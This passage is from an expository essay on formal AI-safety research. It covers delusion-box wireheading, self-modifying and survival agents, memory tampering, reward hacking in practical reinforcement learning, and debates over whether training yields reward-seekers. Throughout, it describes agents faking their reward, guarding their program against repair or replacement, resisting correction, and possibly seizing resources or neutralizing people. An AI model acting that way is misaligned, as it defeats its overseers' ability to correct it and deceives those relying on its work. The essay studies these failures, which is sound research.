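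Suppose events are rated 0.60 under people's earlier values, and 0.55, 0.60 and 0.64 under their values at the next three steps. The changes are −0.05, 0 and +0.04. The action fails the strictest test because the last change is positive. It passes the second test because the average change is slightly negative. The last test multiplies the changes by 1, 2 and 3 and adds them, and the action fails because the total, −0.05 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.07, is positive.

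None of these tests checks whether the action caused the change. If people grow more content with age, the strictest test could assign a value of 0 to every action, including doing nothing. The tests also treat honest persuasion like manipulation. A vacuum cleaner that showed its owner how pleasant a tidy hall can be would fail just as one that drugged her would.

The tests apply only to past actions, so the agent must learn from them which future actions would corrupt people's values. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will learn this, and suggests estimating the probability instead. Such an estimate would depend on future actions resembling past ones. But a more capable agent is more likely to discover a new method of influencing people, which might not resemble any of its past actions.

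## Agents that can rewrite their own code

Hibbard's agents, like those with the delusion box, run a program that nothing in the world can damage. A real robot's program is stored on a chip, and a power surge, an engineer or the robot itself may change it. Such an agent can lose the ability to pursue its goals, so it has reason to protect its program. It may also be able to change the goals themselves, and several researchers tried to prove under what conditions it would not.

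### A program inside the world

In their companion paper of 2011, Orseau and Ring let the environment read the agent's program and react to it. In the delusion paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write the program. Each action has three parts, *a*ₜ = ⟨*d*ₜ, *a*ᵉₜ, *c*′ₜ⟩. As before, *d*ₜ contains the instructions for the delusion box and *a*ᵉₜ is the ordinary action, while *c*′ₜ is the program that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and a program *c*ₜ, which may differ from the one proposed. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment then runs *c*ₜ.

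This requires a new value equation:

*v*ₜ(*h*, *a*) = Σ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · [*w*(*t*, |*h*′|) · *u*(*h*′) + *v*ₜ(*h*′, *c*(*h*′))]

The sum runs over all observations *o*, each of which now includes a program *c*, and *h*′ is the history extended by *a* and *o*. The old equation used the best action at the next step, whereas the new one uses *c*(*h*′), the action that the returned program would take. For example, if an engineer is about to give a robot vacuum cleaner a program that only spins its brushes, the robot predicts that it will only spin its brushes from then on, and it scores that future with its present utility function.

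An agent is mortal in this sense if its program can change into one that no longer pursues its utility function, though the robot's motors may still run afterward. In the companion paper only the agent itself could cause this change, but in the delusion paper the environment could cause it too.

AIXI's equations do not include the possibility that the agent dies. In the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one contributor argues that AIXItl, the bounded version, would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, because it assumes it will keep acting like AIXItl. Another replies that some of the programs AIXItl considers could simulate a robot much like itself, so it could learn what happens when that robot breaks. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 proofs about embeddedness failures are part of the same debate. Connecting AIXItl's output to its program memory would let it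 change its code, but it would have to choose a successor before it knew anything about self-modification, and it would probably choose a useless one.

### The Simpleton Gambit

The companion paper tests self-modifying agents with the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers an agent maximal utility if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that always does the same thing. Heinisch describes this as a Faustian deal. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility maximizer would accept, but one that wrongly believed the offer would lose heavily because it could no longer choose its actions.

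Suppose the vacuum cleaner expects a reward of 0.9 per step from cleaning over the next 1,000 steps, or 900 in total. The gambit offers 1 per step, or 1,000 in total, if the vacuum cleaner becomes a program that only drives forward. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, the vacuum cleaner accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 90% likely to be genuine.

What the environment must offer depends on the agent's utility function:

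- The reward-seeking agent accepts a credible promise of constant maximum reward, since its value equation counts rewards regardless of which program collects them.
- The goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment will satisfy its goal sooner than it could itself. It can reach the goal only once, so it has no use for its intelligence afterwards.
- The prediction-seeking agent accepts a perfectly predictable stream of observations, such as an endless row of zeros.
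- The knowledge-seeking agent is the hardest to tempt. The environment would have to send it observations that rule out more programs than its own experiments could, and a simpleton can never find out what its other actions would have done.

An agent that accepts a genuine offer makes no mistake by its own utility function, because none of these functions assigns any value to staying intelligent.

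### Survival agents

Ring and Orseau also define a survival agent, whose only task is to preserve its program. Its utility is 1 if its program is still the original, *c*₀, and 0 otherwise. Like the reward-seeking agent, it looks *m* steps ahead.

Ring and Orseau's Statement 5 is that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is harmless, but action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent believes this rule strongly enough, it never takes action 0 again. If the rule later changes and action 0 becomes the only way to escape some danger, the agent will not find out. The argument uses the same technique as Orseau's 2010 proof about AIXI.

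Statement 6 is that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is equivalent to an optimal survival agent, where "optimal" means the agent already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a special case. The agent's program must be either the original or one particular simpleton, which always sets the box to output 0. The agent must also see the true reward information next to the faked reward, so that using the box hides nothing from it.

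The argument consists of two implications:

original program ⇒ reward of 1

reward of 1 ⇒ original program

The upper implication holds because an optimal agent always sets the box to output 1. The lower one holds because the only other possible program is the simpleton, which produces a reward of 0. Allowing for a one-step delay, the reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is in place, so it equals the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they value actions the same way.

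The lower implication depends heavily on the choice of simpleton. If the simpleton set the box to 1 instead of 0, the reward-seeking agent would get full reward whether or not its program survived, so it would have no reason to resist replacement. With more programs to choose from, it would also accept a faster one that kept the box at 1, whereas the survival agent would refuse anything but an exact copy of *c*₀. The reward-seeking agent protects whatever keeps its reward at 1, which in this special case is its program, because the box needs new instructions at every step.

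Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude from this result that optimal reward-seeking agents in the real world can behave exactly like survival agents under reasonable circumstances, and they expect learning agents to do the same in the limit. The special case does not establish this, and a learning agent may stop exploring before it reaches that limit.

Mortality creates a conflict for the two agents that must blind themselves to use the box. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then fake its observations. It might also pursue its goal honestly, unless that is more dangerous. Ring and Orseau imagine that the prediction-seeking agent could become a simpleton that passes real observations through the box. It would then make many wrong predictions, so the optimal agent avoids this change. A learning version needs information about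 the world to stay alive, but gathering it means making prediction errors.

Statement 7 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this using a similar agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If an agent receives only predictable input once its code is modified, it must keep its code intact to be surprised. But intact code does not guarantee surprise, so survival is necessary for learning but not sufficient.

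### After the agent seizes its reward

Dewey went further in a footnote, arguing that an agent that had taken over its own reward would gather resources and prevent interference rather than go idle. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a similar danger, in which a reward-seeking agent takes over the world, neutralizes people as threats and then secures maximal reward for itself.

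The model behind Statement 6 supports part of this claim. Once the box outputs 1 at every step, the agent's other actions can affect only how long this lasts. The robot can also protect itself without losing any reward, because it can keep the box at 1 with one part of its action and barricade the door with another. Suppose that at each of the next 1,000 steps there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will replace its program with the simpleton. The robot's expected reward is then about 952 units. Halving the risk raises this to about 975, and eliminating the risk raises it to 1,000, so the robot has a reason to do either.

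However, the model does not determine which actions protect the robot. Gathering resources helps against threats that resources can overcome. If people leave a quiet robot alone but switch off one that hoards batteries, staying quiet is safer. A robot could also settle into a narrow routine, as in Statement 5, and a robot with a short horizon would ignore distant dangers. If all its actions were equally safe, it would take the first one in its list, which might be to do nothing.

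Dewey's claim therefore needs further assumptions about the threats an agent faces and its power to reduce them. These assumptions are plausible for a very capable agent that expects people to try to repair it. A universal agent also has little reason to rule out all threats, because some of the programs consistent with its history may contain one. But the formal result does not prove that the agent will gather resources or attack anyone.

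### When an agent keeps its utility function

An agent that protects its program might still decide to change its utility function. Hibbard cites Schmidhuber's conclusion that the Gödel machine's proof requirement also covers its utility function, so the machine must first prove that its present utility function favours the change. Such a proof is possible in principle. For example, someone might offer a robot that values clean floors to clean a thousand of them if it stops valuing them.

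Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that choose both an action and their next policy. A policy π takes a history *h* and returns a pair ⟨*a*′, π′⟩, where *a*′ is the next action and π′ the policy that will make the choice after it. The value of π is

*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · *v*(π′, *ha*′)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts each later step by the same factor. The policy π* always returns the pair with the highest value. Hibbard's proposition is that π* keeps choosing itself.

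He proves it by contradiction. If switching to some other policy were strictly better than keeping π*, that policy would have to be better after at least one possible next observation. Both policies get the same utility at that point, so the advantage must come from a better choice of action and successor. But π* always makes the best such choice, so the other policy cannot be better.

The first of the proposition's three assumptions is that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The second is constant discounting, which keeps the agent's priorities the same over time. An agent that always looks *m* steps ahead does not have this consistency. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, it would keep postponing the button press. If it could foresee this, it would have a reason to turn itself into a program that presses the button at a fixed time.

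The remaining assumption is that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. This rules out outside damage and also the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment gives the reward only after checking that the agent has become a simpleton.

Hibbard points out that his proposition is not specific to model-based utility functions. It therefore also applies to reward maximizers with constant discounting, which would leave their utility function unchanged but would still use the delusion box. The proposition does not prevent an agent from improving its predictions, because the agent does this by learning from its history, not by choosing a new policy.

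### Judging by present or future utility

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter showed in 2016 that the outcome depends on how an agent values the future. In their model, every action includes a choice of the next policy or the next utility function. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because the agent follows one fixed rule for turning its history into actions. They compare three agents:

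- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have by then.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's current utility function gives 0.6 for each step spent cleaning and 0.1 for each idle step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. While cleaning, the robot can rewrite this function to always return 1. If it does, it will stop cleaning from the next step on.

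| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent expects to go on cleaning in either case, so it might rewrite its function or damage its own circuits by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents is stronger than Hibbard's proposition. Hibbard showed that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but ignorant agents also have such a policy. Everitt and his colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties. For example, the robot may switch to a faster route planner as long as it does equally well by its original utility function. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, so a new policy may contain bad instructions for situations the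 agent never reaches.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do and that its observations do not depend on them. The second assumption again excludes the Simpleton Gambit. If the environment offered the gambit anyway, a realistic agent would refuse if it were offered a new utility function that was always satisfied in return. But if its present utility function counted rewards, it would accept a credible promise of more reward. The theorem also does not cover tampering with inputs. A realistic chess-playing agent would not rewrite its utility function to ignore the game, but it might alter the chess program to report wins.

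Heinisch had drawn a similar distinction in 2012, using agents whose utility function appears on a screen and may change. One agent pursues the function now on the screen, and a second maximizes whatever function the screen will show at each later step. A commenter on Heinisch's post predicted that the second agent would accept the gambit, depending on how much time remained, how much it could gain, and how strongly its present function penalized the change.

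Everitt and his colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent may become a survival agent that guards its new utility function against repair, or may not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open when each outcome occurs. A utility function that assigns 1 to every history, including those in which the agent is off, does not by itself give the agent a reason to stay on. An agent that judged the future by its later utility functions, however, would have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old one.

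The same property that prevents realistic agents from making harmful rewrites also makes them resist correction if their original utility function was wrong. They may switch off their own learning, as Soares feared. They may also remove any part of their program that makes them explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

### Memories that the world can change

An agent with an intact program may still act badly if its memories are false. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's history and asked whether the agent could detect the change.

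An agent can sometimes detect a false memory by checking it against its own program. If a vacuum cleaner's memory shows it turning left where its program would have turned right, the memory must be false. But an environment that can predict the agent's actions can create a false memory that is consistent with its program. Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can do this infinitely often to reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because both may settle into predictable behaviour. Even an agent with a reliable clock would not notice, because the false histories have the right length.

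They argue that an environment can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent in this way only finitely many times, because the environment cannot consistently predict what the agent will do. They add that a full proof would also have to rule out simple transformations that turn one believable history into another.

Memory tampering can also make random behaviour useful. In one example, the environment records the agent's second action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent later takes a different action. After every unrewarded step, it resets the agent's memory to the same content. A deterministic agent always takes the same action when it has the same memory, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin is rewarded half the time. AIXI is deterministic, so it would fail here despite its unlimited computing power.

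An agent that knows its memory may be false does not know how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring suggest judging each possible world by how often it would produce the agent's present memory, with less weight for later steps. Suppose two worlds have equal prior weight, and successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the first world produces the memory only at step 3, it scores 1/8. If the second produces it at steps 3 and 4, it scores 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16, so the agent gives the second world a probability of 0.6. The discount keeps the sums finite, but it also makes the agent favour worlds in which little time has passed, which nothing in its memory justifies.

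### Agents that the environment computes

All these agents still depend on a computer outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes that computer, so the environment runs the agent's program with its own resources. According to Muehlhauser, Orseau and Ring won the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea at that year's AGI conference.

If π₁ is the agent's initial program and π₂, π₃ and so on are its later states, the value of a sequence of states is

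*V*(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · *u*(π₁…πₜ) + *V*(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible next states πₜ

Here γₜ is the weight given to step *t*. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those within a length limit that the programmers choose. The equation has no separate term for actions, because the environment determines everything that happens after the start. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, when they write π₁, and that even they are part of the environment.

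They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the square, called its heart, survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. That square may need sophisticated ways of avoiding gliders, but it need not contain a representation of its utility function.

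An environment that contains the agent's program can also reward that agent less than others. For any reward-seeking agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI and describes a spectrum of partially embedded agents that lie between these extremes and have different opportunities for wireheading.

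The 2012 definition specifies the best program but not how to find it. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that an embedded agent must reason about itself to work out the effects of its actions. They avoid this difficulty by ranking whole programs, but anyone who has to write such a program must deal with it. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares examined agents that, like the Gödel machine, approve a self-modification only with a proof.

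MIRI's announcement of this work, *New paper* (2014), describes the procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. A robot might postpone recharging because it has proved that its successor will recharge, and the successor might postpone it for the same reason.

Fallenstein and Soares also consider the opposite failure, in which the agent cannot approve even obviously good changes. To trust a successor that relies on the same proof system, an agent would have to accept that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, can stop a robot from installing a faster route planner that its designers can see is safe.

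## How close the papers came to machine learning as practised

Ring and Orseau, Dewey, and Hibbard described agents that exist only as equations. Their arguments apply to the programs that people train only if those programs behave enough like the equations. The papers could have come closer to practice by using machine learning theory, analysing algorithms that researchers in the field ran, or running a learning system. All three use some theory, but none works out what a practical algorithm would do, and none trains an agent.

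| Paper | Theory used | Practical algorithms analysed | Systems run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau | Universal prediction and expected reward | None | None |
| Dewey | A definition of reinforcement learning based on AIXI | None | None |
| Hibbard | Markov decision processes, dynamic Bayesian networks, discounting | None, though he cites several | A short search program, but no agent |

### What the authors cited and ran

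Ring and Orseau cite six works: Hutter's 2005 book, his later paper on prediction, Solomonoff's 1978 paper on induction, Schmidhuber on the Gödel machine, Orseau's 2010 proof and their own companion paper. All six concern ideal prediction, ideal agents or programs that reason about themselves. The reward-seeking agent is defined, as in practical reinforcement learning, to act in steps and maximize expected total reward, but the argument never depends on how a program would learn to do this. The closest they come to a practical case is the robot that turns in circles, for which they give no source.

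Only one of the eight references in Dewey's published paper, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, surveys AI methods in general use. Two others are by Hutter, one of them a web page, and two are by Omohundro. The remaining three are Good's 1965 article on ultraintelligent machines, Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk and Nick Hay's *Optimal Agents* (2007).

In the Usenet thread on Dewey's draft, Welch asked how anyone could write an entire paper about reinforcement-learning machines without using the term or citing the field's research. The draft's abstract, which Tyler had posted, refers only to design approaches based on AIXI. The paper published that August names reinforcement-learning agents as its subject in the abstract and has a section on them, but its reference list still contains no research paper on a practical reinforcement-learning algorithm.

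Hibbard came closer to machine learning as practised. His 27 references include the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, work on learning hidden Markov models and dynamic Bayesian networks, and a paper from AGI-11 on compressing observations for reinforcement learning. He used these sources to argue that a computer could calculate his utility function if the agent found its model by an approximate method and matched descriptions to the model with an algorithm that always halts. He conceded that existing algorithms for learning such models needed too much computing power for real-world agents.

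However, he assumed that those algorithms would find a good model and did not examine how they behave. He also treated learning as one of the agent's goals, making the learning algorithm part of the utility function that guides the agent's training. In most practical systems, the learning algorithm is a separate procedure that adjusts the program's parameters, whatever the program's goal.

Hibbard's search through 1,458 candidate models checked one step of his argument. But the program compared each candidate with a fixed sequence that contained no random flips. A learning agent would have had to choose its own actions and cope with the flips.

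Comparing the idealized agent with the programs researchers were training at the time is a better test of the arguments than checking the papers' reference lists. Those lists are weak evidence of what authors knew, especially in a six-page paper.

### Calculated values and learned estimates

AIXI works out the value of an action by considering every possible future. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning since 1989, instead keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each situation *s* and action *a*. The number estimates the total reward that will follow. After each action, the program adjusts one of these estimates:

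*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on *r* and *s*′.

Suppose cleaning gives a robot vacuum cleaner a reward of 0.5 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After enough cleaning, its estimate for cleaning settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. It could also write a 1 into its reward register at every step, which would be worth 10. But it has never done this, so its estimate for writing to the register is still the starting value of 0. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep cleaning forever.

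If the robot sometimes acts at random, it may write to the register by chance. Its estimate of the value of doing so then rises to 2.75, 4.13, 4.81 and 5.16 over the first four attempts. After the fourth, the estimate for tampering is higher than the estimate for cleaning, so the robot stops cleaning, even though it has no understanding of registers or rewards.

A robot that explores at random is much less likely to complete a long sequence of actions than a short one. Suppose that tampering takes ten particular movements in a row, each of which the robot would choose only at random. If it acts at random on one step in ten and picks among four movements, the probability of completing the sequence from a given step is (0.1/4)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 quadrillion. At ten movements a second, the robot would take more than 30 million years on average to complete the sequence, whereas a universal agent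 could learn it from a wiring diagram.

Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has already explored enough matters even more for practical learners. Q-learning's estimates have been proved to approach the true values, but the proof requires the program to keep trying every action in every situation. A robot that met this condition would learn to tamper, but no real robot meets it, partly because some actions would destroy the robot.

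In the thread on Dewey's draft, Welch argued that a practical AI would pick whatever had worked best in similar circumstances rather than simulate the future before every move. Tyler disagreed. He thought machines could predict abstract features instead of raw sensor data, combine actions into habits, and look ahead only when they had a decision to make. He also pointed out that an agent often cannot know its reward without knowing its future circumstances. Welch replied that if a ball were bouncing around a cluttered room, no machine small enough to fit in the room could predict where the ball would be in 20 seconds, so useful predictions reach only a moment ahead.

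In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau distinguished model-free from model-based methods. Q-learning is model-free because it learns only to predict the rewards of actions, and he noted that some people call such methods "blind". Model-based methods also learn how the world works and use this to plan, as AIXI does. The wireheading arguments apply more directly to model-based agents, because these can predict the value of an action they have never tried.

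### One life or many episodes

AIXI has a single life with no restarts. Practical training usually consists of episodes, such as rounds of a game, and the learner starts afresh after each one. This weakens the argument that a reward-seeking agent will protect itself. If an engineer reset the vacuum cleaner after every 1,000 steps, and its training gave it no credit for rewards in later episodes, it would gain nothing by barricading the door against next week's repair. It would still gain by tampering with the register early in an episode, because the faked reward would last until the episode ended.

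Developers also often stop the learning before they deploy a program. The program then runs with fixed parameters and may receive no reward. If it learned to press a reward button during training, it might keep pressing the button after someone had disconnected the button. A universal agent would learn that the rewards had stopped and look for actions that earned more.

### Programs that ran at the time

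A scaled-down version of AIXI was already running when the AGI-11 papers appeared. Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit of input from recent bits, and the search through every future with a random sample of futures.

The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. In Pac-Man, it could detect walls beside it, ghosts in its line of sight and the smell of nearby food, but it could not see the whole maze. It improved with practice but did not reach the best possible play. The experimenters had it act at random some of the time, which AIXI's equations do not require.

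This agent could move Pac-Man but could not tamper with its own reward. Someone could have added an action that set the reward to its maximum, creating a small delusion box. A harder version, in which tampering took several steps, would have tested whether an agent with limited models and foresight could still discover it. None of the three papers includes such an experiment.

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company in London, then used a form of Q-learning to train neural networks to play Atari games, seven in 2013 and 49 in 2015. The network took in recent screen images and estimated the value of each joystick movement. Researchers training programs on these games usually used the in-game score as the reward, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains. The program could only move a joystick and press a button, so it had no direct way to rewrite the score. The score could still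 be a poor measure of good play. In a boat-racing game, for example, a later agent scored highly without finishing the course.

Practitioners had known about such failures for years. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If each circle takes the bicycle 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres back, the program earns 20 points a lap at one point per metre of progress. Subtracting a point for each metre it moves away would bring that total to zero.

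Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalized this repair in 1999. The designer gives each state a number Φ(*s*) and adds a bonus to the reward for every move from *s* to *s*′:

γ · Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

They proved that a bonus of this form does not change which behaviour is best, so such a bonus could help the cyclist learn without giving it a reason to ride in circles.

Ring and Orseau's circling robot has a similar fault, so they could have cited this research for a documented case and a partial remedy. Omitting it does not weaken their main argument, because a delusion box would replace the bonus along with the rest of the reward.

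### Does training make reward the goal?

In a note to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) say that when they discuss an advanced AI's goal system, they do not mean "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". They write that such an agent might wirehead and might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. They mean a future design that values states of affairs, for which they cite Dewey and Hibbard.

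Two writers at Dewey's institute treated wireheading partly as a reason to expect less of reward maximizers, whereas Dewey had worried about what such agents would do if they became very capable. All three assumed that a reinforcement-learning agent has reward as its goal, but that assumption needs evidence when the agent is a trained program.

Tomasik (2014) thought that simple reinforcement learners would not be intelligent enough to wirehead except by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. He tentatively expected more sophisticated agents to understand wireheading and reject it because it would defeat their existing goals. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent fits neither description, because it understands tampering and cares only about the signal. In practice, the question is whether training would ever produce such an agent.

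Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reinforcement learning generally would not produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. In his view, reward strengthens certain behaviour during training, but this does not automatically make the agent want reward.

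The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, shows what he means. It adjusts a network's numbers, θ, after an action *a* in situation *s*:

θ ← θ + α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives the action, and the ∇ term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward that followed, *R*, determines how far to move in that direction. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

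In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reinforce an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI's computations at that moment are probably about trash, so the training strengthens those computations. Later, the AI may work out what the button does. By then it wants trash in the can, and pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, so it doesn't press it.

Dewey gave the same reason why an observation-utility maximizer would not rewrite its utility function. Dewey thought designers would have to give up reward maximization to get such an agent, whereas Turner expects that training with rewards will usually produce one.

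One objection Turner considers is that some algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. He replies that the proofs require a kind of exploration that no sensible real-world agent would do. If the proofs applied to people, he argues, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually travel across the world to get it.

The other objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, an agent that wants to reach red objects will do as well as one that wants reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people with many other aims.

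This answer shows only that selection for reward does not guarantee a desire for reward. The desire could still be likely, since an agent that wanted reward would also do well in the maze. Training on many different tasks could even favour it, because tasks such as solving mazes and writing sonnets may have little in common except the reward. Turner accepts that such training might reinforce thoughts about reward.

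Turner also considers what happens if an AI presses the reward button early in training, while it is exploring. Training would then make it more likely to do so again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what pressing it would do. Dewey distrusted physical barriers because a capable agent could get past them. Turner's barrier only has to last until the agent has other goals, but his approach depends on those goals forming before the agent can reach the button, and on the agent wanting to keep them.

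Turner does not dispute the result for AIXI, which he says "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning has AIXI as its limit.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. This excludes the Atari networks, which choose actions by comparing estimates of future reward, and agents that plan with a learned model. He thought the main lessons would extend to such agents, but that the choice of method would affect which values they acquired.

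### When an agent has to interpret its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, began with an agent that plans in an unknown environment and learns its goal from data. People might send it a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent could conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation could refute this.

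Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner rates the floor on a screen each evening, and the robot's camera reads the number as its reward. The robot may infer that its reward is the owner's rating or that it is whatever number the camera reads, because the two have always matched. It could test this by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward then goes to 1 although the owner is unhappy, the robot has learned that it can get the reward without cleaning the floor.

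The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people can.
- It understands what an experiment might gain or cost, and acts accordingly.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the interpretation that people intended.
- Testing the two interpretations costs little.
- The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some way of intervening probably exists.
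- It can outwit less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about the range of actions fails for an AI restricted to simple actions, but that internet access would greatly widen its options. The Atari programs clearly fall outside the argument, because they do not form hypotheses about where their scores come from and can only operate a joystick. By definition, AIXI meets the assumptions about forming hypotheses and weighing experiments, so the argument extends the older work to agents that are very capable but not perfect.

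In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their argument does not directly contradict Turner's, because they ask what an advanced agent would do if it planned around a goal learned from rewards, whereas Turner doubts that ordinary training would give an agent reward as its main goal. A trained program that met their description would be dangerous even if most trained programs did not meet it.

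### Replies in 2025 and 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the older concern to current systems. It describes training as a search for a policy that maximizes an AI's expected reward, and it traces unwanted goals both to badly specified rewards and to goals that generalize wrongly. The second possibility is compatible with Turner's view, because an agent that has learned the wrong goal from its rewards need not pursue reward at all.

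Turner still rejects the claim that reinforcement learning by definition creates reward maximizers, but he now finds it more plausible that it could create some. In 2022, he imagined agents that acquired other goals long before they learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins, and that text may include claims that clever AIs seek it. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer on its own.

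Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several plausible motives and warns that focusing on it could lead researchers to overlook others that are at least as likely. For example, a coding agent might want reward, want its code to pass the tests, or want its developers to deploy it. All three motives could lead it to write the same code during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, have since developed a way to test trained models for reward-seeking.

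### The authors and their fields

The missing references could be due to insularity, since the authors published within the small artificial general intelligence community and often cited one another. This explanation fits Dewey best, because he wrote his paper at a non-profit outside academic machine learning.

Ring knew the practical field from his own research, having written his 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin on reinforcement-learning agents that build new skills on old ones. Orseau earned his doctorate in 2007 and became an associate professor at AgroParisTech the same year. Hibbard developed software for visualizing weather data at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center.

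Orseau later joined DeepMind, after Google had bought it. Ring co-founded Cogitai, a company that worked on continual learning. Dewey moved to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and then to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where he worked on risks from AI. Hibbard continued to write about the ethics of AI.

Research on universal agents also overlapped with deep reinforcement learning. Shane Legg, who had studied under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind. Veness and David Silver worked on both the AIXI approximation and the 2015 Atari paper. These contacts between the fields do not make up for what the three papers left out. Ring's background suggests that he and Orseau knew of practical algorithms but omitted them because they were asking a different question.

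In an interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that the problem of placing an agent inside its environment was "probably not very relevant for applied machine learning" but very important for artificial general intelligence. When people complained that his and Ring's framework was too hard to use, he replied that they should blame the real world.

He called reinforcement learning very promising because its researchers look for the most general methods that remain usable. He also thought approximating AIXI was a plausible route to general AI, and he suggested, as a bold guess, that recurrent deep neural networks might be another. But he wanted designs backed by proofs, because he could not see how else anyone could be confident that a system would work correctly on its own for decades.

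### Starting with the ideal case

Studying an ideal agent helps distinguish a flawed goal from a lack of ability. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent already plans perfectly and still uses the delusion box, so a better model or more training would not stop it. If a trained robot tampers with its reward, its designers may still hope that such improvements will help. Showing this difference required no experiment, and in 2011 no existing program was capable enough for a convincing one.

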